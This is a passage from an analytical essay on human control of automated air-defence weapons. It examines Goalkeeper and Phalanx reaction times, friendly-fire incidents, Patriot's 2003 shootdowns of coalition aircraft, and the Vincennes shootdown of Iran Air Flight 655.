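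A delay also leaves less time to correct the aim. Without a delay, the first shells reach the missile when it is 915 metres away. If the radar can measure the miss only at that point, the corrected shells reach the missile at about 560 metres, and shells corrected a second time reach it at about 340 metres. With a one-second delay, the first shells reach the missile at 500 metres, and the gun has time for only one correction.

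However, the 5.5-second figure has weak support. It goes back to a web page about the Dutch navy's air-defence frigates that dates from 2006 or earlier. Neither Thales nor General Dynamics gives the figure in its description of Goalkeeper, and it is unclear whether it comes from a trial, a simulation or a specification.

It is also unclear when the timing starts. A sea-skimming missile can come over the radar horizon more than 20 kilometres away, but the figure implies detection at 4 kilometres. The figure may therefore be the shortest time in which the system can deal with a missile that appears very late, rather than the time it usually has. If the radar detects the missile at 20 kilometres, 27 seconds pass before it comes within 1,500 metres. A person could use those seconds to examine the track and approve the shot in advance, without losing any of the gun's firing zone. The table shows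 how much of the zone is lost when a person approves the shot only once the gun is ready to fire, as in Phalanx's manual mode.

It is also unclear whether 1,500 metres is the distance at which the gun starts firing or the distance at which the first shells hit. For shells to hit at 1,500 metres, the gun must fire when the missile is about 2,400 metres away. It could then keep firing for about 2.8 seconds, so a two-second delay would leave 0.8 seconds of firing rather than none. According to NavWeaps, however, Goalkeeper fires for only about 0.2 seconds per engagement, or 14 rounds. If that is right, a one-second delay would mainly leave less time for further bursts. But under any of these interpretations, a person who waits until the missile is in range has less than three seconds to act.

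### Debris, range and numbers

A gun can hit a missile and still fail to protect the ship, because the wreckage keeps moving toward it. At Mach 2, wreckage covers the last 300 metres in 0.44 seconds and falls only about a metre on the way. From a height of 5 metres, it takes one second to fall into the sea and can travel almost 700 metres in that time. Air resistance slows the lighter pieces, but heavy ones may well reach the ship if the gun destroys the missile within that distance. If an operator's approval takes one second, so that the first shells meet the missile 500 metres from the ship, any hit will be close enough that heavy wreckage may well reach the ship.

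One remedy is to destroy the warhead in the air so that it doesn't explode on the ship. Thales says that Goalkeeper's ammunition and rate of fire make it powerful enough to do this. But wreckage can still kill, even when the target is much less dangerous than a missile. During an exercise in February 1983, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Antrim hit a target drone at close range. The wreckage bounced off the water and struck the ship, where it started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

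Because of its short range, the gun protects little beyond its own ship. Early on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm missiles at the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. One soon fell into the sea. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, reports that the supporting frigate USS Jarrett did not fire its Phalanx because the other missile was out of range. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot that missile down with longer-range missiles.

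Saturation attacks, in which more missiles arrive at once than the defender can handle one by one, are even harder to stop. If two Mach 2 missiles arrive together, the defender has the same 1.8 seconds to deal with both. If they approach from directions 90 degrees apart, the mount needs 0.9 seconds to turn from one to the other, and the tracking radar must then lock on again. NavWeaps suggests that Goalkeeper can deal with two pairs of sea-skimming missiles as little as five seconds apart, but does not give their speed.

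The guns may also run out of ammunition. Phalanx carries 1,550 rounds, according to the U.S. Navy, enough for about 20 seconds of fire at the full rate. Naval Gazing estimates that the smaller magazine of early versions would have been enough for about five targets before the crew had to reload by hand.

The Dutch defence ministry has decided to replace Goalkeeper for reasons like these. In Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2018), a member of parliament asked why some frigates would keep the gun when it could no longer cope with the fastest weapons. The ministry did not dispute that the gun had this limit, and said that modern missiles combine high speed with complicated flight paths and stealth, which makes them hard for radar to detect.

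In its 2021 letter, the ministry also mentions the danger of many missiles at once. It concludes that a modern close-in weapon needs guided ammunition, which can change course after the missile turns. The ministry chose the Rolling Airframe Missile and a guided 76-millimetre shell. It also considered lasers but judged them not yet ready. Commanders will be able to set the new system to react automatically, as they can with Goalkeeper.

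### USS Gravely and the attacks near Hormuz

Most of the public evidence on how well these guns work comes from trials. Thales cites American trials in which Goalkeeper destroyed three types of live missile, but gives neither their speed nor the distance. The one clear success in combat came on 30 January 2024, when the American destroyer USS Gravely stopped a Houthi cruise missile with its Phalanx.

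*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reports that a senior defence official confirmed that distance. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* says officials told CNN that American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and that no American ship had needed Phalanx against the Houthis before.

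The missile's exact type is not public. If it flew at Mach 0.9, it took more than half a minute to fly from eight miles away to one mile away, and would have hit the ship about six seconds later. So unless the crew detected the attack late, they would have had some time to use longer-range missiles. They may have fired some and missed, or had a reason not to fire. The official declined to explain why the gun was necessary, but denied that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated.

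The public accounts also do not specify whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode. If it was in automatic, an automatic weapon saved the ship after the outer layers of defence had failed; if an operator pressed the button, manual mode was fast enough on this occasion. Either would be important evidence about human control, but at present the case shows only that Phalanx can stop a real anti-ship missile in combat. It is also weak evidence about supersonic missiles, which leave far less time to respond.

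Ships faced more attacks during the 2026 fighting around the Strait of Hormuz, but the public knows even less about how they stopped them. On 7 May, Iranian forces used missiles, drones and small boats against the American destroyers Truxtun, Rafael Peralta and Mason as they passed through the strait. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Protects U.S. Warships Transiting Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that none of the ships was hit, but does not give the number or type of the missiles, or the weapons that stopped them.

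Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, reports that another destroyer, USS Spruance, downed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a deployment that ended in November. Again, the weapons used and their modes are not public. The destroyers also carry longer-range missiles, so their guns may not have fired at all, and the attacks are not evidence for or against automatic fire.

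### Shots at the wrong target

On the afternoon after the Silkworm attack on the Missouri, the Jarrett's Phalanx fired at harmless chaff. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and the British destroyer HMS Exeter mistook the smoke for a sign of a missile launch and warned the other ships. The Missouri fired chaff, which came down between it and the Jarrett. According to Parken, the Jarrett's crew had already set the gun to engage automatically. It locked on to the chaff, and several of its rounds hit the Missouri, injuring nobody. The Navy described the damage as superficial.

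Other accounts place this shot during the real attack that morning. In Parken's version, it happened in the afternoon, when there was no missile to stop, which makes the mistake look worse.

The gun picked the wrong target by itself, but people had raised a false alarm, fired chaff in response, and left the gun in automatic with a friendly ship in its line of fire. It remains unclear how the chaff, a cloud of metal strips, passed a threat test based on speed and course. An operator who had to approve the shot might have recognised the chaff, but he would have had to do so just after hearing that a missile was coming.

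The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* lists one Phalanx case among the friendly-fire incidents of the war and attributes much of what went wrong in all of them to poor visibility. That explanation fits the tank crews in the report better than a radar-aimed gun, though it may help explain why the Exeter's crew misread the smoke.

Human action played a larger part when a Japanese destroyer, the Yugiri, shot down an American A-6 Intruder on 4 June 1996. The aircraft was towing a target for the destroyer's Phalanx crew to practise on during an exercise in the Pacific, but the gun hit the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the first explanation was a mechanical fault and the later one was human error. Investigators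 concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

The seriousness of this error depends on the length of the tow cable, and the two countries disagreed about it. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was 100 metres long. At 340 knots (175 metres per second), a target 2.5 miles behind arrives about 23 seconds after the aircraft, so the officer only had to wait. With a 100-metre cable, it arrives about half a second later, and nobody could have timed the shot safely. The American figure is more believable, because it is hard to imagine anyone planning to fire live ammunition at a target 100 metres behind two airmen.

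The accounts do not give the gun's mode, but the order to fire means that a person authorised the shooting, either by having someone press the button or by releasing the gun to fire automatically. The threat test could hardly have corrected the officer's mistake, because the aircraft and the target flew at the same speed on the same course, and any speed limits that allowed the gun to fire at one also allowed it to fire at the other. It is also possible that the radar found the right target first and then followed the cable up to the aircraft.

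Later versions of Phalanx have cameras, which The War Zone credits with helping to avoid friendly fire. These cameras would have helped the Yugiri's crew, who had time to look, much more than a crew with a Mach 2 missile two kilometres away.

An earlier exercise had exposed a weakness in the last step of the sequence. In October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone off the American east coast, then fired again because it still treated the falling drone as a threat. The rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The second burst seems to have been automatic, though the mode is uncertain here too. The human error was to fire with another ship beyond the target.

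Unintended shots can also happen outside the automatic sequence. In May 1994, the Phalanx on USS Lake Erie fired two rounds over Pearl Harbor while sailors were testing its firing circuit. Navy investigators found that the crew had not properly carried out the inspections that should have revealed the rounds in the gun.

Phalanx rounds hit the Missouri and the Iwo Jima, although the guns were not aiming at either ship. Phalanx is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, but its rounds can fly about 5.5 kilometres. A crew that leaves the gun in automatic mode therefore has to keep friendly ships and aircraft out of a much larger area than the gun can defend.

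## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: automatic defence that shot down friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot is a truck-mounted system of radars, computers and interceptors that protects troops and bases on land. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries had to pick out a few enemy missiles from among friendly coalition aircraft, which flew about 41,000 missions. The batteries stopped the Iraqi missiles they fired at, but they also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

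On the best evidence, a person approved the shot at the Tornado. The shot at the F/A-18 was automatic, and followed an order that the officer did not intend as an order to fire. Even so, accounts often treat both shootdowns as cases of a machine firing by itself.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

A battery's radar detects an object, and the battery's computer starts a track. The computer classifies the object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF challenge. Two soldiers in a truck called the engagement control station see the result as a symbol on their screens. A command centre at battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

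In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These arrangements are known respectively as having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop". In both modes the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

John Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to fight off a Soviet nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much more likely. His main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, so once a crew switches it on, they have few ways to influence what the computer does.

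When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to stop Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that left crews too little time to carry out each step themselves. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, report that crews engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" both in that war and in Iraq in 2003.

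The mode seems to depend on the type of target, since Hawley describes batteries as being in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If so, a crew could let the system fire at ballistic missiles automatically and still decide whether to fire at anything else.

### Why the batteries were set up to fire fast

The crews expected a heavy attack. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, was embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), he recalls intelligence briefings that Iraq would probably strike first, with missiles carrying weapons of mass destruction. The crews would have minutes, perhaps only seconds, to stop a missile flying at up to three times the speed of sound. On 20 March a battery shot down a missile over Kuwait, and Army commanders credited the battery with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

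Failing to stop a single chemical warhead could therefore have killed far more people than shooting down an aircraft by mistake. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but a crew could defend its battery without permission from higher command against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

There were warnings that the screens could be wrong. Riggs saw them display missiles that did not exist. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers there said they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. An internal Army report later found that a battery in Jordan had experienced the same problem before the invasion, but nobody had told Patriot units in Kuwait.

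### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), a Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado started its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming directly at the battery. The system sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew launched in self-defence, and the interceptor hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres), killing both men aboard instantly.

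Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes the Tornado's descent as much steeper than a normal landing, but the inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, found that the Tornado had followed the published procedures for speed and height. If that is right, other aircraft on the same approach could also have looked like missiles.

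Both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had IFF problems. The Tornado's encrypted system, Mode 4, had passed its check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely explanation is a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but its crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But a power failure could also have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1, so loading the codes might not have saved the aircraft.

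The crew also lacked their communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. They therefore reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

The summary states that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide, but it does not name the firing mode. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the system needed human approval for each shot and that the operator accepted its wrong identification. Hawley implies that Patriot units were in automatic mode by then. Both accounts can be right if automatic fire applied only to ballistic missiles, because the computer had put the Tornado in a different class.

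Accounts also differ on how long the crew had. The inquiry gives one minute, while Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its users. The inquiry's figure is more convincing because the investigators were studying this particular shot and had statements from American witnesses, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing, as an example of how little time ballistic missiles allow. It is also possible that the crew had a minute and used only a few seconds of it. A minute is more than twice the 26 seconds a ship has to launch an interceptor against a Mach 2 sea-skimmer.

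The American investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the investigation found the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it considered the rules part of the problem. Five of the eight contributory factors it listed concern Patriot, and only one concerns the aircraft's IFF.

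### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley reports that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready. This allowed time for the check, but it also meant that an order to get ready could set off a launch.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that a Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile, and the battery's crew concluded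 that they were the target.

This was evidently Echo Battery, the unit Riggs had been with before his programme's crew left. His unnamed Army sources said its screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's own position. The symbol also looked more credible than earlier false tracks because it indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile.

Each report made the other crews more confident, according to Central Command, but the reports were probably not independent. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, says that Patriot radars working close together could produce a false missile track when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the radar that seemed to confirm the missile had helped produce the false track.

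Seconds before the predicted impact, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs's sources describe the same sequence and say that two interceptors were in the air before anyone could check the target's speed.

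According to Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is probably closer to the words used, because his team read the official inquiries' documents and Riggs had reported much the same thing three years before the laboratory published its review. The summary may describe the order by its effect.

According to Hawley, a shot at a missile that did not exist could hit a real aircraft because the newest Patriot interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. With no missile there, the seeker found White's F/A-18 instead.

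IFF could have done little about this, because a false track has no transponder to answer a challenge and a crew would expect no reply from a real missile either. According to Riggs's sources, the radars were showing friendly aircraft in the area at the time, but the crew could not tell from this that the missile was false.

Someone could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. The disagreement is hard to settle because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

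About 100 miles further south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 also changed to a missile on Alpha Battery's screens. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the front and had more time. According to Riggs's sources, they waited to look at the flight data and did not fire.

### Nine missiles and two aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

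The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims that Patriot intercepted all nine of the missiles it engaged, and argues that it undoubtedly saved many lives. The argument is reasonable, since a single missile could have killed many people in a crowded assembly area. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries did not fire at another six missiles because of where they were going to land.

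But Patriot was set up for a much heavier attack than nine missiles in 30 days. The board compared the missiles with the 41,000 coalition flights and calculated a ratio of about 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile. The radars of some 60 deployed batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown. The board concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation, with crews who had learned to trust the software, was poorly suited to these conditions.

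The board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had already rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". The board also criticised air-defence systems for sharing so little data that a battery could be "very much alone".

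The Army Research Laboratory's assessment reported that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft, which is the figure people quote most often. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the laboratory counted eleven engagements by American units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. It counted each target as one engagement, regardless of how many interceptors the battery fired at it.

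*Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, or three out of twelve, because it includes a case in which a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery. The battery did not fire, so 18 per cent is the better figure for mistaken engagements.

The risk to a friendly pilot was far lower than 18 per cent, since two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The 18 per cent also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had engaged 90 missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2 per cent, but just as many airmen would have died. With so few actual engagements, one fewer mistake would have cut the share from 18 to 10 per cent.

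### Operators who became supervisors

The assessment began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley argued that the crew's training had not kept up with changes in their job. As the Army added automation over the years, the soldiers in the truck went from operating a weapon to supervising a computer that operated it. The designers left them whatever tasks the computer could not handle, without finding out whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified targets. It was assumed that operators would make up for this, but nobody tested whether they could, and their training did not warn them about the problem.

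Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds in 1991 made the Army more confident in it. Over the following years the Army cut its crews' training and experience, and taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question. They practised fixed routines, which the Army's own inquiry criticised as "rote drills". Hawley had warned about much of this in an unpublished paper in 1992.

A supervisor needs different skills from those that such drills teach. They have to know how the computer classifies a track, recognise situations it handles badly, and step in within seconds after hours in which nothing has happened. Hawley argues that without training in these skills, the system is in practice fully automatic even if a person sits at the controls. The Tornado case fits this argument well. The operator had to approve the shot, but the Army's training had created automation bias by teaching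 crews to trust the computer and showing them few examples of false alarms.

*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, because the problems with IFF left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. It puts more blame on how the Army and Raytheon developed the software, with soldiers trying it only when it was too late to change the design. Hawley largely agrees about the development process, and he also warned against blaming the operators too much.

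Hawley's own view of what people can do is a harder problem for his argument. By 2017 he was calling reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation", and was no longer sure what adequate training would be. Training can teach a crew which tracks to doubt, but it is less clear that it can keep them alert through the long hours when nothing happens.

Some evidence suggests that a crew's attitude affects whether it fires. The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, Echo Battery's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with the command centre. Its officers were authorised to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were apparently friendly aircraft. Nobody had retrained the crew overnight, so the change must have come from what they had just been through. The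 same distrust could have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

### What the Army changed and what the tests found

After the second shootdown, the Air Force's first remedy was to bar the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. A similar restriction was still in place in 2017.

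Most of the later proposals tried to give crews better information and more control. The Defense Science Board wanted to involve operators more in firing decisions, repair Mode 4, and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also recommended training with confusing scenarios and surprises. The British wanted a controller to check each aircraft's IFF after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added satellite radio links to battalion command centres and improved the classification software.

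The Army tested a major software upgrade in 2006, along with a new command post that would take firing decisions away from the two people in the truck. The command post resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley's team took part in the evaluation and found that mistaken engagements, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent".

The soldiers in the test had not reached the required standard in training, so the test does not prove that the new design was bad. It suggests that new software is not enough without better-trained people. According to Hawley, those who asked to release the upgrade for use mostly ignored these problems.

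By 2017 he saw some progress. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, and it taught crews how to question a classification. But training was not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were proficient, and the old errors still turned up in tests, especially when events were unscripted.

### Would slower firing have helped?

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have stopped classifying the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile once its flight path changed. Waiting is also risky, since a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed soldiers nearby. But all nine missiles that Patriot stopped were ballistic missiles, so making crews wait longer before firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles would not have let any of them through.

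The F/A-18 is a harder case. A few more seconds would have let Echo Battery check the target's speed, which should distinguish an aircraft from a missile. But if interference had created the track, the computer might also have shown a missile's speed for it. Alpha Battery's experience suggests that a check could work, but Alpha was not the predicted target, so it could wait.

Delay would also have made real ballistic missiles harder to stop. At three times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 10 kilometres in ten seconds, and commanders wanted to hit these missiles high up in case they carried chemicals. Public sources do not show how much time the crews had to spare in the nine successful engagements, so nobody outside the military can tell how many would have failed with a ten-second delay.

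Putting the launchers on standby was an attempt to slow the system down. It failed because the system fired when the launchers became ready, without anyone deciding to fire. In semi-automatic mode, Echo's launchers could have become ready without firing, and someone would then have had to approve the shot. That person might well have approved it, given a few seconds to decide, a credible symbol on the screen and a predicted impact on their own position.

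## USS Vincennes, 1988, and USS Gettysburg, 2024: wrong shots that people approved

A rule that a person must approve each shot protects friendly and civilian aircraft only if that person can recognise them. The captains of two American cruisers did not recognise the aircraft they shot down. The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing about 290 people. The USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, though its two crew members ejected in time. Both ships had the Aegis combat system, which can fire by itself, but investigators treated each shot as the captain's decision.

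### Aegis and the rules a captain sets beforehand

Aegis links a ship's radars, computers and missile launchers, and shows its tracks on the crew's consoles and on large screens in front of the captain.

The crew can choose how much of an engagement to automate. In manual mode, operators carry out each step. In the semi-automatic modes, the computer prepares the shot, but a person has to take the last step. In Auto-Special, as in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, the system launches by itself under rules the crew entered earlier. These rules can be narrow, so a captain has finer control than a Patriot crew had with its nearly all-or-nothing automatic mode.

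The real rules are secret, but a simple rule might cover any track within 20 kilometres that is faster than 300 metres per second and lower than 50 metres. A Mach 2 sea-skimming missile meets all three conditions. An airliner climbing through 4,000 metres at 200 metres per second meets only the first, so the system would ignore it even if the crew was nervous. If the captain also feared an attack by aircraft and removed the limits on speed and height, the same airliner would become a valid target.

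Commanders give prior authorisation to people as well as to machines. Forces News describes NATO's weapon control states, which limit when missile crews may fire. Under "Weapons Hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on orders. Under "Weapons Free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. A broken identification system is much more dangerous under "Weapons Free", because the crew may fire at any aircraft the system fails to recognise.

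### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The fullest account of the airliner's loss is the Navy's own inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team had unusually good evidence, because Aegis had recorded what the radar measured and which buttons most of the operators pressed. The team relied mainly on crew members' memories of what they had said and believed.

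Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran at 06:47 Greenwich time, 27 minutes late, for a short flight to Dubai. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes, and Captain Will Rogers gave the boats most of his attention. At 06:50 one of his ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre.

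The crew had reasons to expect an attack from the air. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown out to support a sea battle in April. The crew was also under the more aggressive orders that followed the attack on the Stark.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
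| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Rogers told his admiral that he meant to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of a descent began shortly afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The ship launched the first of two missiles |
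| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hit |

Several people had to act before the missiles left. The missile system supervisor asked for the order again and got it, then pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned a key. These steps prevented the ship from firing without an order, but none included another check of the target. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was not working, and the crew had put the other in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting, so it could not fire by itself.

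Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, more than eight times the 26 seconds a ship has to launch an interceptor against a Mach 2 sea-skimmer. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, who reviewed the inquiry, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was busy with the gunboats until the aircraft was about ten miles away. Rogers did use part of the extra time well. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, his air-defence adviser recommended firing, but he waited because the ship had picked up no radar signals from it.

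Rogers might have waited longer. At 383 knots, the airliner would have needed 94 seconds to reach the ship from 10 nautical miles. The missiles hit it at eight miles, so missiles fired when it was five miles away would have hit it at about four, and Rogers would have gained 47 seconds. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that by then it would soon have been too late to use the ship's Standard missiles, and that the aircraft was already close enough to attack. Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles. But an F-14 would have had to come within two miles to drop bombs, and Fogarty found no record of any F-14 being used that way. The case for firing at ten miles therefore depended heavily on the possibility that Iran had fitted its F-14s with missiles.

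### How an airliner became an F-14

Only military aircraft use Mode II of IFF, while both civilian and military aircraft can use Mode III. Flight 655 answered in Mode III throughout its flight. But the identification supervisor on the Vincennes saw a Mode II reply with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

Fogarty's explanation is that the supervisor's IFF equipment kept interrogating the area around the Bandar Abbas airfield after the airliner had left. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it departed and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but an operator had to move the IFF range setting by hand. A duct over the sea was trapping radio waves that morning, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship.

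The reply appeared only once or twice, and Aegis never linked it to the airliner. But the supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen. After that, the crew addressed their warnings on the military distress frequency to an "Iranian fighter".

A sailor checked the airline schedules for the aircraft but found no matching flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The crew also warned the aircraft repeatedly on the international distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with air traffic control to listen to it, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

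The crew may have been too ready to treat an aircraft's silence as hostile. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew with that experience would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But airliners were common in the region. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through its air traffic control centre in Oman in one week that July.

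At about 06:51, one officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers and the air-defence adviser that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides some 18 miles away, also thought the aircraft was harmless. It was not going to pass close to his ship, it gave off no radar signals, and he did not consider the F-14 much of a threat to ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Two of his crew remembered recognising it as a regular pilgrim flight, but the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing this. Carlson then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. His judgement was better than Rogers's, but it was easier to make because the aircraft was not flying towards him.

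Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American force in the Gulf, also approved the engagement but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data from the ship and had to rely on Rogers's report of an F-14, so his approval was not an independent check.

### Climbing or descending

The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missile hit it. The crew's own radio warnings gave roughly the right altitudes, from 4,000 feet at 06:49 to 10,000 feet at 06:52. But in the 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending towards his ship and picking up speed.

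The reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. He feared the officers had forgotten about it during the fight with the gunboats, so he called out reports on the voice circuit at every opportunity and was shouting towards the end. Three others in the room supported his account, but they may have got the idea from him.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how the crew could have believed the opposite of what their instruments showed. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously changes new information to fit the situation he expects. The coordinator expected an attack, and an attacking aircraft would descend.

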